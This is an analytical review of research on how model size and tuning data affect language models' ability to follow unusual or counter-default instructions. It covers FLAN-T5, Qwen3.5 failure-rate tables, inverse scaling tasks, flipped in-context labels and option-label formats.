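Some of FLAN-T5's training prompts include worked examples, some ask for step-by-step reasoning, and some invert a task, giving the model the answer and asking it to write the question. Without the inverted tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7. FLAN-T5 therefore had some practice at producing different outputs from the same material.

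The main thing missing from FLAN-T5's training was long responses. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, compared a sample of the FLAN data with ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with chatbots and then shared. On average, FLAN's prompts were five times as long as ShareGPT's, while ShareGPT's responses were eleven times as long as FLAN's. A typical FLAN item is a long passage followed by a short answer, and FLAN-T5's eight-word endings fit that pattern.

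Wang and colleagues also tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each dataset, so architecture, size and pretraining stayed constant. They had GPT-4 compare the outputs with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 open-ended instructions. The version tuned on FLAN data won 3.2% of the comparisons, and the ShareGPT version won 70.5%. The FLAN version scored slightly higher on MMLU, so it was not worse across the board. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned on FLAN data won 3.1%, so the larger model's size did not make up for the data.

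These win rates exaggerate the difference in instruction following. Across the models that Wang and colleagues tuned on different datasets, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in a response, so GPT-4 may largely have rewarded longer and more varied answers.

*INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) provides similar evidence for T5 itself. It compared FLAN-T5 with Flan-Alpaca, a T5 model of the same size (11 billion parameters) tuned on 52,000 instructions and responses that GPT-3 had generated. ChatGPT rated how relevant each model's creative writing was to the prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. FLAN-T5 averaged 2.50 and Flan-Alpaca 3.70, although FLAN-T5 was better at solving problems. When asked to explain different positions on whether ethics should constrain research, FLAN-T5 wrote two sentences and took one side. Relevance is a looser standard than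 meeting a stated condition, but the models' architecture and size cannot explain the gap because both were the same.

For the story endings, nobody held the other factors constant, and FLAN-T5 differs from the chat models in several ways besides its tuning data:

- **Architecture.** The open chat models are decoder-only, though the Google DeepMind comparison of the two designs suggests that this matters little after tuning.
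- **Pretraining.** T5 trained on about 1 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 7-billion LLaMA with Llama 2 and kept the tuning data the same, the average score across their tests rose from 38.3 to 45.7.
- **Date.** FLAN-T5 came out in November 2022 and the chat models in 2023 and 2024, so their developers had more time to improve every stage of training.

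FastChat-T5, an encoder-decoder model, would allow a cleaner comparison. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Natural Language Generation Tasks* (2024) describes it as FLAN-T5-xl tuned further on ShareGPT conversations. Hida and colleagues did not include it. If FastChat-T5 scored about 0.87 on the story test, compared with 0.684 for FLAN-T5-xl, chat data would explain most of the gap. If it scored near 0.684, pretraining would be the better explanation.

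The number of instructions per input may matter too. *MUFFIN* (2023) tunes T5 models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on data that pair each input with many instructions, so the input alone does not determine the answer. The story test likewise pairs each story with several questions. The MUFFIN models generalised well to new tasks, which the paper attributes partly to their having learned to focus on the instruction.

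### Tuning FLAN-T5 on conditions

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Unified Controllable Text Generation via Regular Expression Instruction*, trained FLAN-T5-xl directly on examples with conditions. They wrote the conditions in a markup based on regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text. The markup specifies which words must appear and in what order, how many words the new text must have, and where in a passage it goes.

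The tuned model included all the required words every time. When it also had to write an exact number of words, it succeeded on 99.9% of items. It scored 99.7% on a combination of conditions that was not in its training data, which required a sentence of a set length, containing a set verb, that fits between two given sentences. GPT-3.5, which was given eight worked examples in the prompt but no extra training, scored 94.0% when the conditions were written in the markup and 28.0% when the same conditions were written in plain English.

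In one case, the tuned model had to follow a sentence about Jim's lack of confidence in his home repair skills with nine words, including "attended". It wrote "Jim bought new gloves and attended a home repair", which passes because it meets both conditions, but makes little sense.

The success rates also overstate the model's reliability. If an output broke a condition, the program discarded it and tried again, up to 512 times for FLAN-T5 and 8 times for GPT-3.5. With 512 independent attempts, a model that met the conditions 1% of the time would produce a valid output for 99.4% of items. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the first attempt succeeded. The model also learned to number each word as it wrote, which helped it count, and the program removed the numbers afterwards.

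Even so, the experiment shows that an encoder-decoder model with 3 billion parameters can produce text that meets exact conditions on words and length. It does not show how much the tuning contributed, because Zheng and colleagues did not run the original FLAN-T5-xl with the same number of attempts. On the story task, retrying until the output passes would also require a reliable judge.

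## The case that larger models follow instructions better

Larger versions of FLAN-T5 wrote better story endings, but the largest still did worse than smaller chat models. Both results are compatible with the view that scale is the main explanation. The claim is that, among models trained the same way, a larger one is more likely to act on an unusual condition. This does not imply that a large model will beat a smaller one trained differently.

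The proposed explanation is that small models have limited capacity. Training constantly rewards a model for finding the right label for a hotel review but rarely for changing that label as instructed, so a small model may have little capacity left to learn the second skill.

### Accuracy on new tasks

Wei and colleagues found the first evidence for a size threshold in 2021. They tuned models of five sizes (422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters) on about 40 tasks. They then tested the models on three kinds of task left out of the tuning: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering factual questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning.

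Tuning substantially improved the two largest models, but the three smaller ones did worse on the new tasks after tuning than before. Wei and colleagues suggest, as a potential explanation, that the tuning tasks had used up the small models' capacity, though they did not measure capacity.

A year later, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) varied both model size and the number of tuning tasks in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, the paper that introduced FLAN-T5. In a companion study, Longpre and colleagues did the same with five sizes of T5, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. They tuned each on random subsets of the Flan 2022 collection, from 8 tasks to the full set of more than 1,800.

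This grid partly tests the capacity explanation. If tuning tasks compete for capacity in a small model, adding more of them should eventually lower accuracy. On tasks that were in every training mixture, accuracy did fall slightly after peaking at around 200 tasks, and the larger models peaked later and lost less. On MMLU, the knowledge test that stood in for new tasks, accuracy kept rising up to the full collection for every model size except the smallest. A T5 model with 250 million parameters was still gaining from extra tasks, although it was far smaller than the models that tuning had harmed in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

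Wei and colleagues compared tuned models with untuned ones, while the grid experiment compared a little tuning with a lot. Even so, a fixed size threshold somewhere above 8 billion parameters now looks unlikely. The 2021 threshold probably depended as much on the data and models of the time as on size.

Larger models also did not always outscore smaller ones from other families. FLAN-T5-xl, with 3 billion parameters, scored 50.3 on MMLU without worked examples, while OPT-IML-Max, with 175 billion, scored 49.1. Longpre and colleagues estimated that about 94% of the tasks used to tune OPT-IML were also in the Flan collection, so a wider range of training tasks does not explain the smaller model's higher score. Pretraining, architecture and the format of the training prompts could all have contributed.

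However, none of these results shows whether larger models are better at meeting a condition stated in an instruction. The task in MMLU is to choose the correct option, which is also the model's default answer. A model that ignored the wording of the instruction and always chose the best option would get a high score. A better test would use instructions to do something the model would not have done anyway.

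### Instructions to avoid bias

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested chat models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same human feedback data. Most comparisons of model size can't control the tuning data this well.

Their clearest result comes from Winogender, a set of sentences about people's jobs. The model has to fill in a missing pronoun, as in "The nurse notified the patient that _ shift would be ending in an hour." Across occupations, the team correlated the model's probability of choosing a female pronoun with the share of women in that job in the United States. A correlation of 1 means the pronouns track the employment statistics, and 0 means they are unrelated.

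Without any further instruction, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size. Adding a request to avoid bias and gender stereotyping lowered the correlation in models with 22 billion or more parameters, but not in models with up to 13 billion. When the 175-billion-parameter model first wrote out how it could avoid stereotypes, the correlation dropped to about zero, mainly because the model switched to "their". When a different instruction gave the percentages of male and female pronouns to use, the same model's correlation rose to nearly 1.

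This is good evidence that larger models follow instructions better. The baseline was the same at every size, so any difference between sizes must come from how the models responded to the instruction. Opposite instructions also shifted the largest model's output in opposite directions, which would not have happened if it wrote "their" regardless of the instruction.

The team's other two tests provide less evidence about small models, because those models showed little bias to begin with. BBQ consists of questions that a model might answer by relying on a stereotype. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable with the phone, although the text gives no clue. Models below 22 billion parameters showed almost no bias on these questions even without the instruction. At 175 billion, the instruction cut the bias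 score by about 43%, or by 84% when the model reasoned in writing first. On a test about admitting law students to a class, models below 52 billion parameters treated Black and white applicants about equally with or without an instruction to disregard race.

The law school test also shows that a model can respond to an instruction without fully following it. After 50 steps of feedback training, the 175-billion-parameter model was 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black applicant than an otherwise identical white one, despite the instruction. After about 600 steps there was no difference, and after 1,000 steps it was 10 points more likely to admit the Black applicant. The model's size stayed the same, so the amount of feedback training determined whether it treated the applicants equally. I would not read much into the equal treatment at 600 steps, since the model seems to have been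 shifting from one bias to the other.

Later tests contradicted the 22-billion threshold. In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on seven models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. All those with at least 3.8 billion gave fairer answers when told to avoid stereotypes. The 3.8-billion model, Microsoft's Phi-3, outperformed Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on BBQ, with and without the instruction. Liu and colleagues credit its safety tuning as well as its size.

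Liu and colleagues' own threshold of 3.8 billion parameters is no firmer. Two of the three smaller models were versions of GPT-2, which predates instruction tuning, and they could not answer in the required format. The models also came from different developers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no open model family covered the whole size range with a single training procedure. Their results do show that a newer model, less than a third the size of Ganguli and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, could respond to an instruction that had no effect on the older one.

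Another drawback of using an instruction to avoid stereotypes as a test of size is that the model needs to know what a stereotype is. Ganguli and colleagues think their larger models had gained two abilities, following instructions and understanding concepts such as bias and discrimination. A threshold in the results could reflect either one. A cleaner test would use a condition that any model able to do the task should also understand.

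### Wrong options, opposite labels and doubled answers

Farajidizaji and Raina used simpler conditions like these in July 2026. They tested the five sizes of Qwen3.5 on nine datasets. The models were asked to pick a wrong option on three datasets, give the opposite sentiment on another three, and double an arithmetic answer on the rest. The researchers worded each request in three ways. For multiple choice, the shortest version was an instruction to answer incorrectly, and the longest was an instruction to determine the correct option and then select a different one.

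Their failure rate, P(ŷₙₛ = y | ŷₛ = y), counts only the items that the model gets right when asked normally.

The 27-billion model's results on Multi-class Sentiment, a set of 3,276 short informal texts, show why the formula leaves out the other items. The published figures are averages over three wordings, so these counts are approximate:

- Asked for the true sentiment, the model labelled 2,956 texts correctly and 320 incorrectly.
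- Asked for the opposite, it repeated the true label on 81 of the 2,956. The failure rate is 81 / 2,956 = 2.7%.
- It also gave the true label on 246 of the 320 texts that it had misread the first time.

In the last group, the model followed the instruction by reversing its own wrong label, which gave the right one. But if we simply counted true labels, we would class all 246 texts as failures and put the rate at 10%.

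These are the average failure rates in per cent, by number of parameters:

| Dataset | Task | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | Wrong option | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | Wrong option | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Wrong option | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Multi-class Sentiment | Opposite label | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
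| Rotten Tomatoes | Opposite label | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| FinancialPhraseBank | Opposite label | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| MAWPS | Doubled answer | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| ASDiv | Doubled answer | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| MultiArith | Doubled answer | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The largest model failed much less often than the smallest on all nine datasets, and less than 9% of the time on eight of them. On RACE-Middle, a set of reading-comprehension questions for middle-school students, the smallest model chose the correct option again almost every time, while the largest did so about one time in 24.

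The sentiment results are the best evidence that the improvement with size is more than a gain in general competence. On Multi-class Sentiment, accuracy under the standard instruction rose only from 88% to 90% as size increased, while the failure rate fell from 96% to 3%. The small model could already classify the texts about as well as the large one, but it didn't respond differently when the instruction changed.

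The largest model was also less sensitive to wording. On FinancialPhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news, its failure rate had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across the three wordings, compared with 27 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 47 points for the 9-billion-parameter model.

### Where the larger model did worse

Failure rates did not fall with every increase in model size. From 0.8 to 2 billion parameters, they rose on all three multiple-choice datasets. The largest rises were on OpenBookQA, from 70.6% to 83.6%, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, from 79.8% to 92.1%.

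Guessing could explain much of this. Suppose both models ignore the changed instruction, and that each knows some of the answers and makes a fresh random guess at the rest. On ARC-Challenge, the smaller model is right 65% of the time under the standard instruction and the larger one 80%. A larger share of the smaller model's correct answers would then be lucky guesses, which it often would not repeat. The expected failure rates would be 87% for the smaller model and 94% for the larger one, a gap of 7 points compared with the actual 12. This is only a rough estimate, because a model's guesses are not random. But the 0.8-billion model probably looks better than the 2-billion one mostly because its answers are less consistent.

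The 9-billion model's results are more of a problem for the view that scale matters most. It did worse than the 4-billion model on two of the three sentiment datasets, and its failure rate on FinancialPhraseBank averaged 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47 points. Because failure rates must lie between 0 and 100%, these figures are possible only if one of the three wordings gave a rate of about 6% or less and the other two gave at least 65%.

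The 9-billion-parameter model can read a financial sentence and reverse the label. It did this nearly every time with one phrasing of the request, but mostly gave the true label with the other two. A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain those failures. Part of the improvement from 9 to 27 billion parameters seems to be that the larger model follows the request in all three phrasings.

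The third exception is MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems. The 9-billion-parameter model solved about 141 and gave the undoubled answer again on about 7 of those. The 27-billion-parameter model solved about 175 and gave the undoubled answer again on about 31. The failure rate rose from 5.2% to 17.7%, with a spread of nearly 9 points across wordings. Farajidizaji and Raina describe this as the largest model sometimes reverting to the familiar objective despite being very accurate. This did not happen on ASDiv, and the rise on MAWPS was small compared with the spread across wordings. It would therefore be premature to conclude that large models are worse at doubling.

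### How much of the improvement comes from size

The middle of the table is harder to interpret than the two ends. The 9-billion-parameter model's 25.1% on RACE-Middle is almost exactly the chance level for four options. The model may have followed the instruction on three questions out of four, or the word "incorrectly" may have made it choose a letter without regard to the question. The 27-billion-parameter model's 4.2% is easier to interpret, because a model can only score that far below chance if it identifies the correct option and avoids it.

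The doubling task has the opposite problem, since a low failure rate there does not mean success. If the answer to a problem is 12, the model should write 24, but the measure counts a failure only if it writes 12. An answer of 20 is also wrong but is not counted. The 2-billion-parameter model had a 24% failure rate on MAWPS, but Farajidizaji and Raina do not report how many of its other answers were correct doubles. In the other two tasks, every answer except the original one satisfies the request, so the problem does not arise.

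The test conditions may also have favoured large models. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' written reasoning, and for the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks they read the answer from the scores for the first token. The model therefore had to find the true answer and change it before writing anything. It does this work in a sequence of layers, each processing the previous layer's output. According to the model cards from Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops these models, the 4-billion model has 32 layers and the 27-billion model has 64, so the larger model can carry out twice as many steps in a row before its first token. Some of its advantage may come from this extra depth, and a small model might make up for that part by writing out the intermediate answer.

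Switching off reasoning also affected the five models differently. The larger Qwen3.5 models reason in writing by default, while the two smallest answer directly, according to copies of their model cards (AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 2B* and *Qwen3.5 0.8B ONNX*). The study therefore took only the larger models out of their normal mode, which would, if anything, make them look worse than they are in ordinary use.

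A smaller inconsistency is that the models did not all run the same way on sentiment and arithmetic. The three smallest ran on rented processors at a numerical precision the researchers chose, and the two largest ran through a commercial service that set its own precision. Any change between 4 and 9 billion parameters on those tasks, including the odd results for the 9-billion model, coincides with this switch. All five models ran through the same service for multiple choice, so those results are the most reliable of the three sets.

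The most serious doubt is whether the models were trained the same way. Farajidizaji and Raina attribute the improvement to scale because, they write, the five models share an architecture and a post-training recipe and differ chiefly in size. Qwen's documentation does not establish that the recipe was shared. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the release announcement from February 2026, describes one reinforcement-learning framework that supports models of all sizes, but models trained with the same software can still differ in their data, rewards and amount of training. The announcement gives no breakdown by size and leaves further results to a technical report that was still to come.

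A developer has good reasons to train models of different sizes differently. It might train its small models to imitate its large ones, or give the small ones less reinforcement learning because they benefit less from it. The different default modes show that Qwen did not treat all its models identically. If the 27-billion-parameter model was tuned on more unusual requests than the 0.8-billion-parameter one, the tuning data would explain part of the improvement in the table.

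The older experiments by Wei and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues used the same tuning data at every size but measured only accuracy on new tasks. Farajidizaji and Raina measured the more relevant outcome, whether the model acts on a changed instruction, but could not control the tuning. Ganguli and colleagues' Winogender test comes closest to doing both, because it used the same feedback data at every size and included a condition that changes the answer. Its results support the claim that size itself helps with following instructions, at least for models of that period.

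Results from one model family might also not carry over to others. Murthy and colleagues found the same upward trend in Qwen2.5, but that is an earlier family from the same developer. Larger models also do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. How size affects prompts with many conditions at once is a separate question.

### Size compared with a newer recipe

Qwen's own test results cover a wider range of sizes. They include IFEval, IFBench and MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations. These scores are for models that reason in writing before they answer:

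| Qwen3.5 model | IFEval | IFBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.0 | 21.0 | 18.9 |
| 2 billion | 78.6 | 41.3 | 33.7 |
| 4 billion | 89.8 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 9 billion | 91.5 | 64.5 | 54.5 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 | 76.5 | 60.8 |
| 122 billion (10 billion active) | 93.4 | 76.1 | 61.5 |
| 397 billion (17 billion active) | 92.6 | 76.5 | 67.6 |

Every increase in size up to 27 billion parameters raised all three scores. Beyond that, only the MultiChallenge score kept improving. The two largest models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, fewer than the 27-billion model uses, so the results don't show whether size stops helping or whether the scores depend on active parameters rather than total parameters.

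IFEval also does not capture much of the difference that Farajidizaji and Raina found. Between 4 and 9 billion parameters, the IFEval score rises by less than 2 points, while the failure rate on RACE-Middle falls from 81% to 25%. Part of this mismatch may come from reasoning, which was on for IFEval and off for the other test. IFEval also contains few conditions that conflict with a default answer.

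The comparison with the previous generation is less favourable to scale, because a newer training recipe mattered more than size on IFEval and IFBench. Qwen reports that Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters (22 billion active), scored 87.8 on IFEval and 51.7 on IFBench. It is almost sixty times as large as the Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, but the smaller model beat it on both tests and came within about a point of it on MultiChallenge. Alibaba Cloud attributes the post-training gains over Qwen3 mainly to a large expansion of the tasks and environments used in reinforcement learning, although the pretraining changed as well.

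The newer recipe did not help every small model. With written reasoning off, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 61.2 on IFEval, according to Qwen, while the older 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 68.2.

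## The case that learned answers override the request at any size

The larger Qwen3.5 models usually picked a wrong option or an opposite label when told to. But increasing size may not fix this kind of failure in general, because a larger model may also have a stronger tendency to give its default answers.

The model complies when the instruction favours the requested answer more strongly than the input favours the default one. Both effects may grow with model size. If they grow equally, a larger model will be no better at following unusual requests, and if the input's effect grows faster, it will be worse.

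Recent evidence suggests that D does grow. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines prompts that press a model to give up a correct factual answer. When two sizes of an instruction-tuned model received the same question, the larger one favoured the correct answer by a wider margin in 94.1% of comparisons. Users want this firmness when someone is pushing a falsehood, but not when they have deliberately asked for a wrong answer. The study covers only the first situation, so it supports the premise about D but does not settle the question about R.

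### Negated prompts

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, wrote two opposite prompts for each of nine datasets. In one, the model is given the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings. The original prompt asks for a natural ending and the negated prompt asks for an unnatural one, so the correct answer is reversed.

As GPT-3 grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, it did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones. Untuned OPT models showed the same trend, as did two instruction-tuned families, T0 and InstructGPT.

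A simpler explanation than D outgrowing R is that the models made the same choice under both prompts. For GPT-3, the average of the two scores stayed at about 50% on every task, as it would if they did. A model that picks the sensible ending a share *a* of the time under both prompts scores *a* on the original prompt and 1 − *a* on the negated one, so the average is always one half. A small model might score 60% and 40%, and a large one 80% and 20%. The larger model does worse on the negated prompt only because it is better at recognising sensible endings. The experiment therefore shows that size did not make these models respond to the word "unnatural", but it does not show that size made them respond to it less.

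Training on negated prompts did not solve the problem either. When Jang and colleagues tuned OPT models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on negated prompts, scores on those prompts rose, but scores on the original prompts fell by about as much, so the average stayed near 50%. The models had apparently replaced one default with another. On samples from three of the datasets, three 13-year-olds beat the best method for language models by 31.3 points on the average of both prompts.

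Jang and colleagues conjecture that negation is rare in pretraining text, so a large model may treat a word like "not" as a grammatical error and ignore it. They did not test this, and it fits their own prompts poorly, since none of the nine contains "not". The prompts use "incorrect", "inappropriate" and "unnatural" instead.

### Redefined symbols and altered quotations

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. "Larger" here means trained with more compute, whether from more parameters or more data. The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. They awarded no first or second prizes, partly because the tasks did not show convincingly enough that the failures would matter in practice.

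The organisers blame four of the 11 results on strong defaults from pretraining. Two of these tasks are especially close to an ignored condition:

- **Redefine.** The prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 4 and the default answer is 3.
- **Memo Trap.** The prompt asks for a quotation ending in the word "heavy" and begins it with "Absence makes the heart grow". The default ending is "fonder".

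The model's answer is whichever of the two options it assigns the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The items were clear to people, since human contractors agreed with the answer key on every item they checked from both tasks.

On Redefine, the largest model in every series did worse than the smallest. On Memo Trap, most series scored steadily lower as the models grew, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model. In a third task, Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Scores on this task fell more steeply with size in two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had tuned on human feedback or ratings, although that training was supposed to make the models more obedient.

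Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, replied by running all 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. These are the percentages of correct answers on the three tasks:

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
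| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |

On six of the 11 tasks, including Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, performance was U-shaped, falling and then rising as models grew. It improved throughout on one task and kept getting worse on four, including Redefine. Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task", such as completing the famous quotation. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized one can do only the distractor, which gives the wrong answer, and a large one can ignore the distractor and do what the prompt asks.

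They call this explanation speculative, and it fits some results better than others. The smallest PaLM was close to chance on Memo Trap, as the explanation predicts. But it was well above chance on the other two tasks, perhaps because a weak model copies from the prompt when it hasn't learned a strong competing answer. If so, the small model was right without really following the instruction, and the drop on Redefine comes from the larger models' better knowledge of π.

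The U-shape is also less encouraging than it sounds because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap, it chose the requested ending over the famous one only 40.2% of the time. The first drop in the U can't be attributed to size alone, since the smallest PaLM trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. Among those three, accuracy on Resisting Correction improves at each step, and accuracy on Memo Trap dips slightly before rising. Accuracy on Redefine falls by 21 points, which I think is the best evidence in the contest that learned answers override the request.

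Even on Redefine, the large model did not lack ability. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the 540-billion-parameter model's score rose from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine and from 40.2% to 57.8% on Memo Trap.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the prize tasks on much newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and varied how long each model reasoned. All three did better on Resisting Correction with more reasoning, while the trends on Memo Trap and Redefine were mixed. The experiment did not vary model size, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size.

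### Flipped labels in examples

A user can also make an unusual request by example. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 labelled examples of each class and then a new item to label. In one version the labels were flipped, so every glowing film review was labelled "negative" and every harsh one "positive". A model that follows the examples should call the next glowing review "negative".

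The team scored answers against the true labels, so a low score means the model followed the flipped labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with normal examples and 22.5% with every label flipped. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's score fell only to about chance.

The strong-default view predicts the opposite. The larger models presumably had firmer associations with the word "positive" but still overrode them, so R must have grown faster than D. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the same trend in newer models of up to 8 billion parameters, with the examples gaining weight relative to the meaning of the label words.

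Flan-PaLM is PaLM after tuning on academic tasks phrased as instructions. With every label flipped, untuned PaLM scored as low as 31%, but no size of Flan-PaLM fell meaningfully below 50%. Tuning did not make the models worse at learning from examples in general. When the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the untuned version by 9.6 points. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened the models' reliance on what words mean more than it strengthened their ability to learn from examples.

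I doubt that this applies to every kind of instruction tuning. The model that followed flipped labels so well, text-davinci-002, belongs to the InstructGPT family, which is also instruction-tuned. The more likely cause is the kind of data Flan-PaLM was trained on, in which the label "positive" always meant positive. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) supports this explanation. It describes tuning models on examples labelled with arbitrary symbols, so that they have to work out each label's meaning from the prompt. These models followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones at every size, although their training contained no flipped labels.

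### Label words that contradict the answer

Examples leave the model to infer the rule. Li and colleagues stated it outright, without examples, and varied how far the label words agreed with what the models had learned. For a film review, they used these labels:

| Type | Label for a positive review | Label for a negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | positive, 1, yes | negative, 0, no |
| Neutral | foo, bar, sfo, lax, lake, river | bar, foo, lax, sfo, river, lake |
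| Flipped | negative, 0, no | positive, 1, yes |

For a positive review, the correct output is "positive" under a natural prompt, a word such as "lake" under a neutral one, and "negative" under a flipped one. The review and the required judgement stay the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the label words.

Li and colleagues did this with 100 items from each of nine datasets. Three datasets cover sentiment or emotion, and three cover inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two are about whether a pair of sentences or questions means the same thing, and one is about whether a description is subjective. They tested five sizes of FLAN-T5, two of OPT-IML, two of the chat model Vicuna, and six OpenAI models up to GPT-4.

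Larger models generally did better on natural and neutral labels. Models of up to 30 billion parameters lost accuracy when the label was a neutral word like "lake", but the strongest OpenAI models lost almost none. Neutral labels are a fair test of whether a model can apply an arbitrary rule, and size clearly helps with that.

On flipped labels, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell and then recovered as the model grew, while OPT-IML's only fell. Both families did worse than chance. Vicuna and the OpenAI models improved with size but remained well short of their natural-label scores, ChatGPT by 11.8 points and GPT-4 by 15.7. GPT-4 was the stronger model on natural labels and had the larger gap, but two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

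Those gaps are averages over three kinds of flip. For the largest model in each family, swapping 0 and 1 was easiest, swapping "no" and "yes" was harder, and swapping the names of the labels themselves was hardest. One would expect this order if D depends on how tightly a word is tied to its meaning.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not simply guessing on the hardest flip, although both averaged close to 50%, which Li and colleagues compare to random guessing. Their results differed sharply by dataset. GPT-4 lost only 5 points on film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) but 99 on SICK, an inference dataset, while ChatGPT gained 1 point on SST-2 and lost 96 on SICK.

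Li and colleagues guess that the extra reasoning in inference causes the failures, but the kind of task is only part of the explanation. Both GPT-4 and ChatGPT handled flipped labels when judging whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. On pairs of news sentences, GPT-4 handled them and ChatGPT did not, although the task is nearly the same.

Asking the models to think step by step raised both OpenAI models' scores a lot on inference but did little for sentiment, where it made ChatGPT worse on all three datasets. Even then, ChatGPT scored 16.8 points below its natural-label score, and GPT-4 scored 24.3 points below its own. The largest FLAN-T5, Vicuna and OPT-IML models were still worse than chance.

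Four solved examples helped GPT-4 far more. In a follow-up with slightly later versions of both models, its average on the hardest flip rose from 58.4% to 88.4%, close to the 91.7% it scored on natural labels with examples. GPT-4 could evidently do the swap, so lack of ability doesn't explain its failures without examples. The examples may have confirmed that the odd instruction was deliberate, since "If sentence 1 entails sentence 2, output 'contradiction'" looks like a typing error. ChatGPT rose only from 52.1% to 56.4%, and lack of ability remains a plausible explanation for its failures.

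### Option labels that change format

The default answer can also be a format. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested models on single, simple commands, which they call atomic instructions. They labelled the options in MMLU multiple-choice questions with letters, numbers or Roman numerals, without changing the questions or the options themselves, and told the model to respond with only the label.

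They tested 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. These are some of the individual scores, with the versions that Lim and Lim list:

| Model | Parameters | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 13.1 | 62.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 70.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
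| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 79.9 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 44.7 | 44.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 55.9 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 29.1 | 65.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 47.5 | 80.6 | 8.4 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 7 billion | 25.7 | 49.6 | 8.4 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | 56.6 | 58.6 | 45.4 |

Lack of knowledge cannot explain the differences within a row, because a model that can find option 2 knows enough to find option B. Lim and Lim also removed the text of the options, so that any permitted label would be right about a quarter of the time. The models averaged 23.3% with numbers but only 13.9% with letters, because many of their outputs were not permitted labels. They often wrote a number when the prompt required a letter or a Roman numeral.

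The strict scoring counts "B. Kidney" as wrong when the prompt asks for only the letter, so the scores don't separate different ways of breaking the format. Most of the models ran in compressed 4-bit form. The largest ones answered only about 700 MMLU questions, though that is enough to establish a gap of 72 points.

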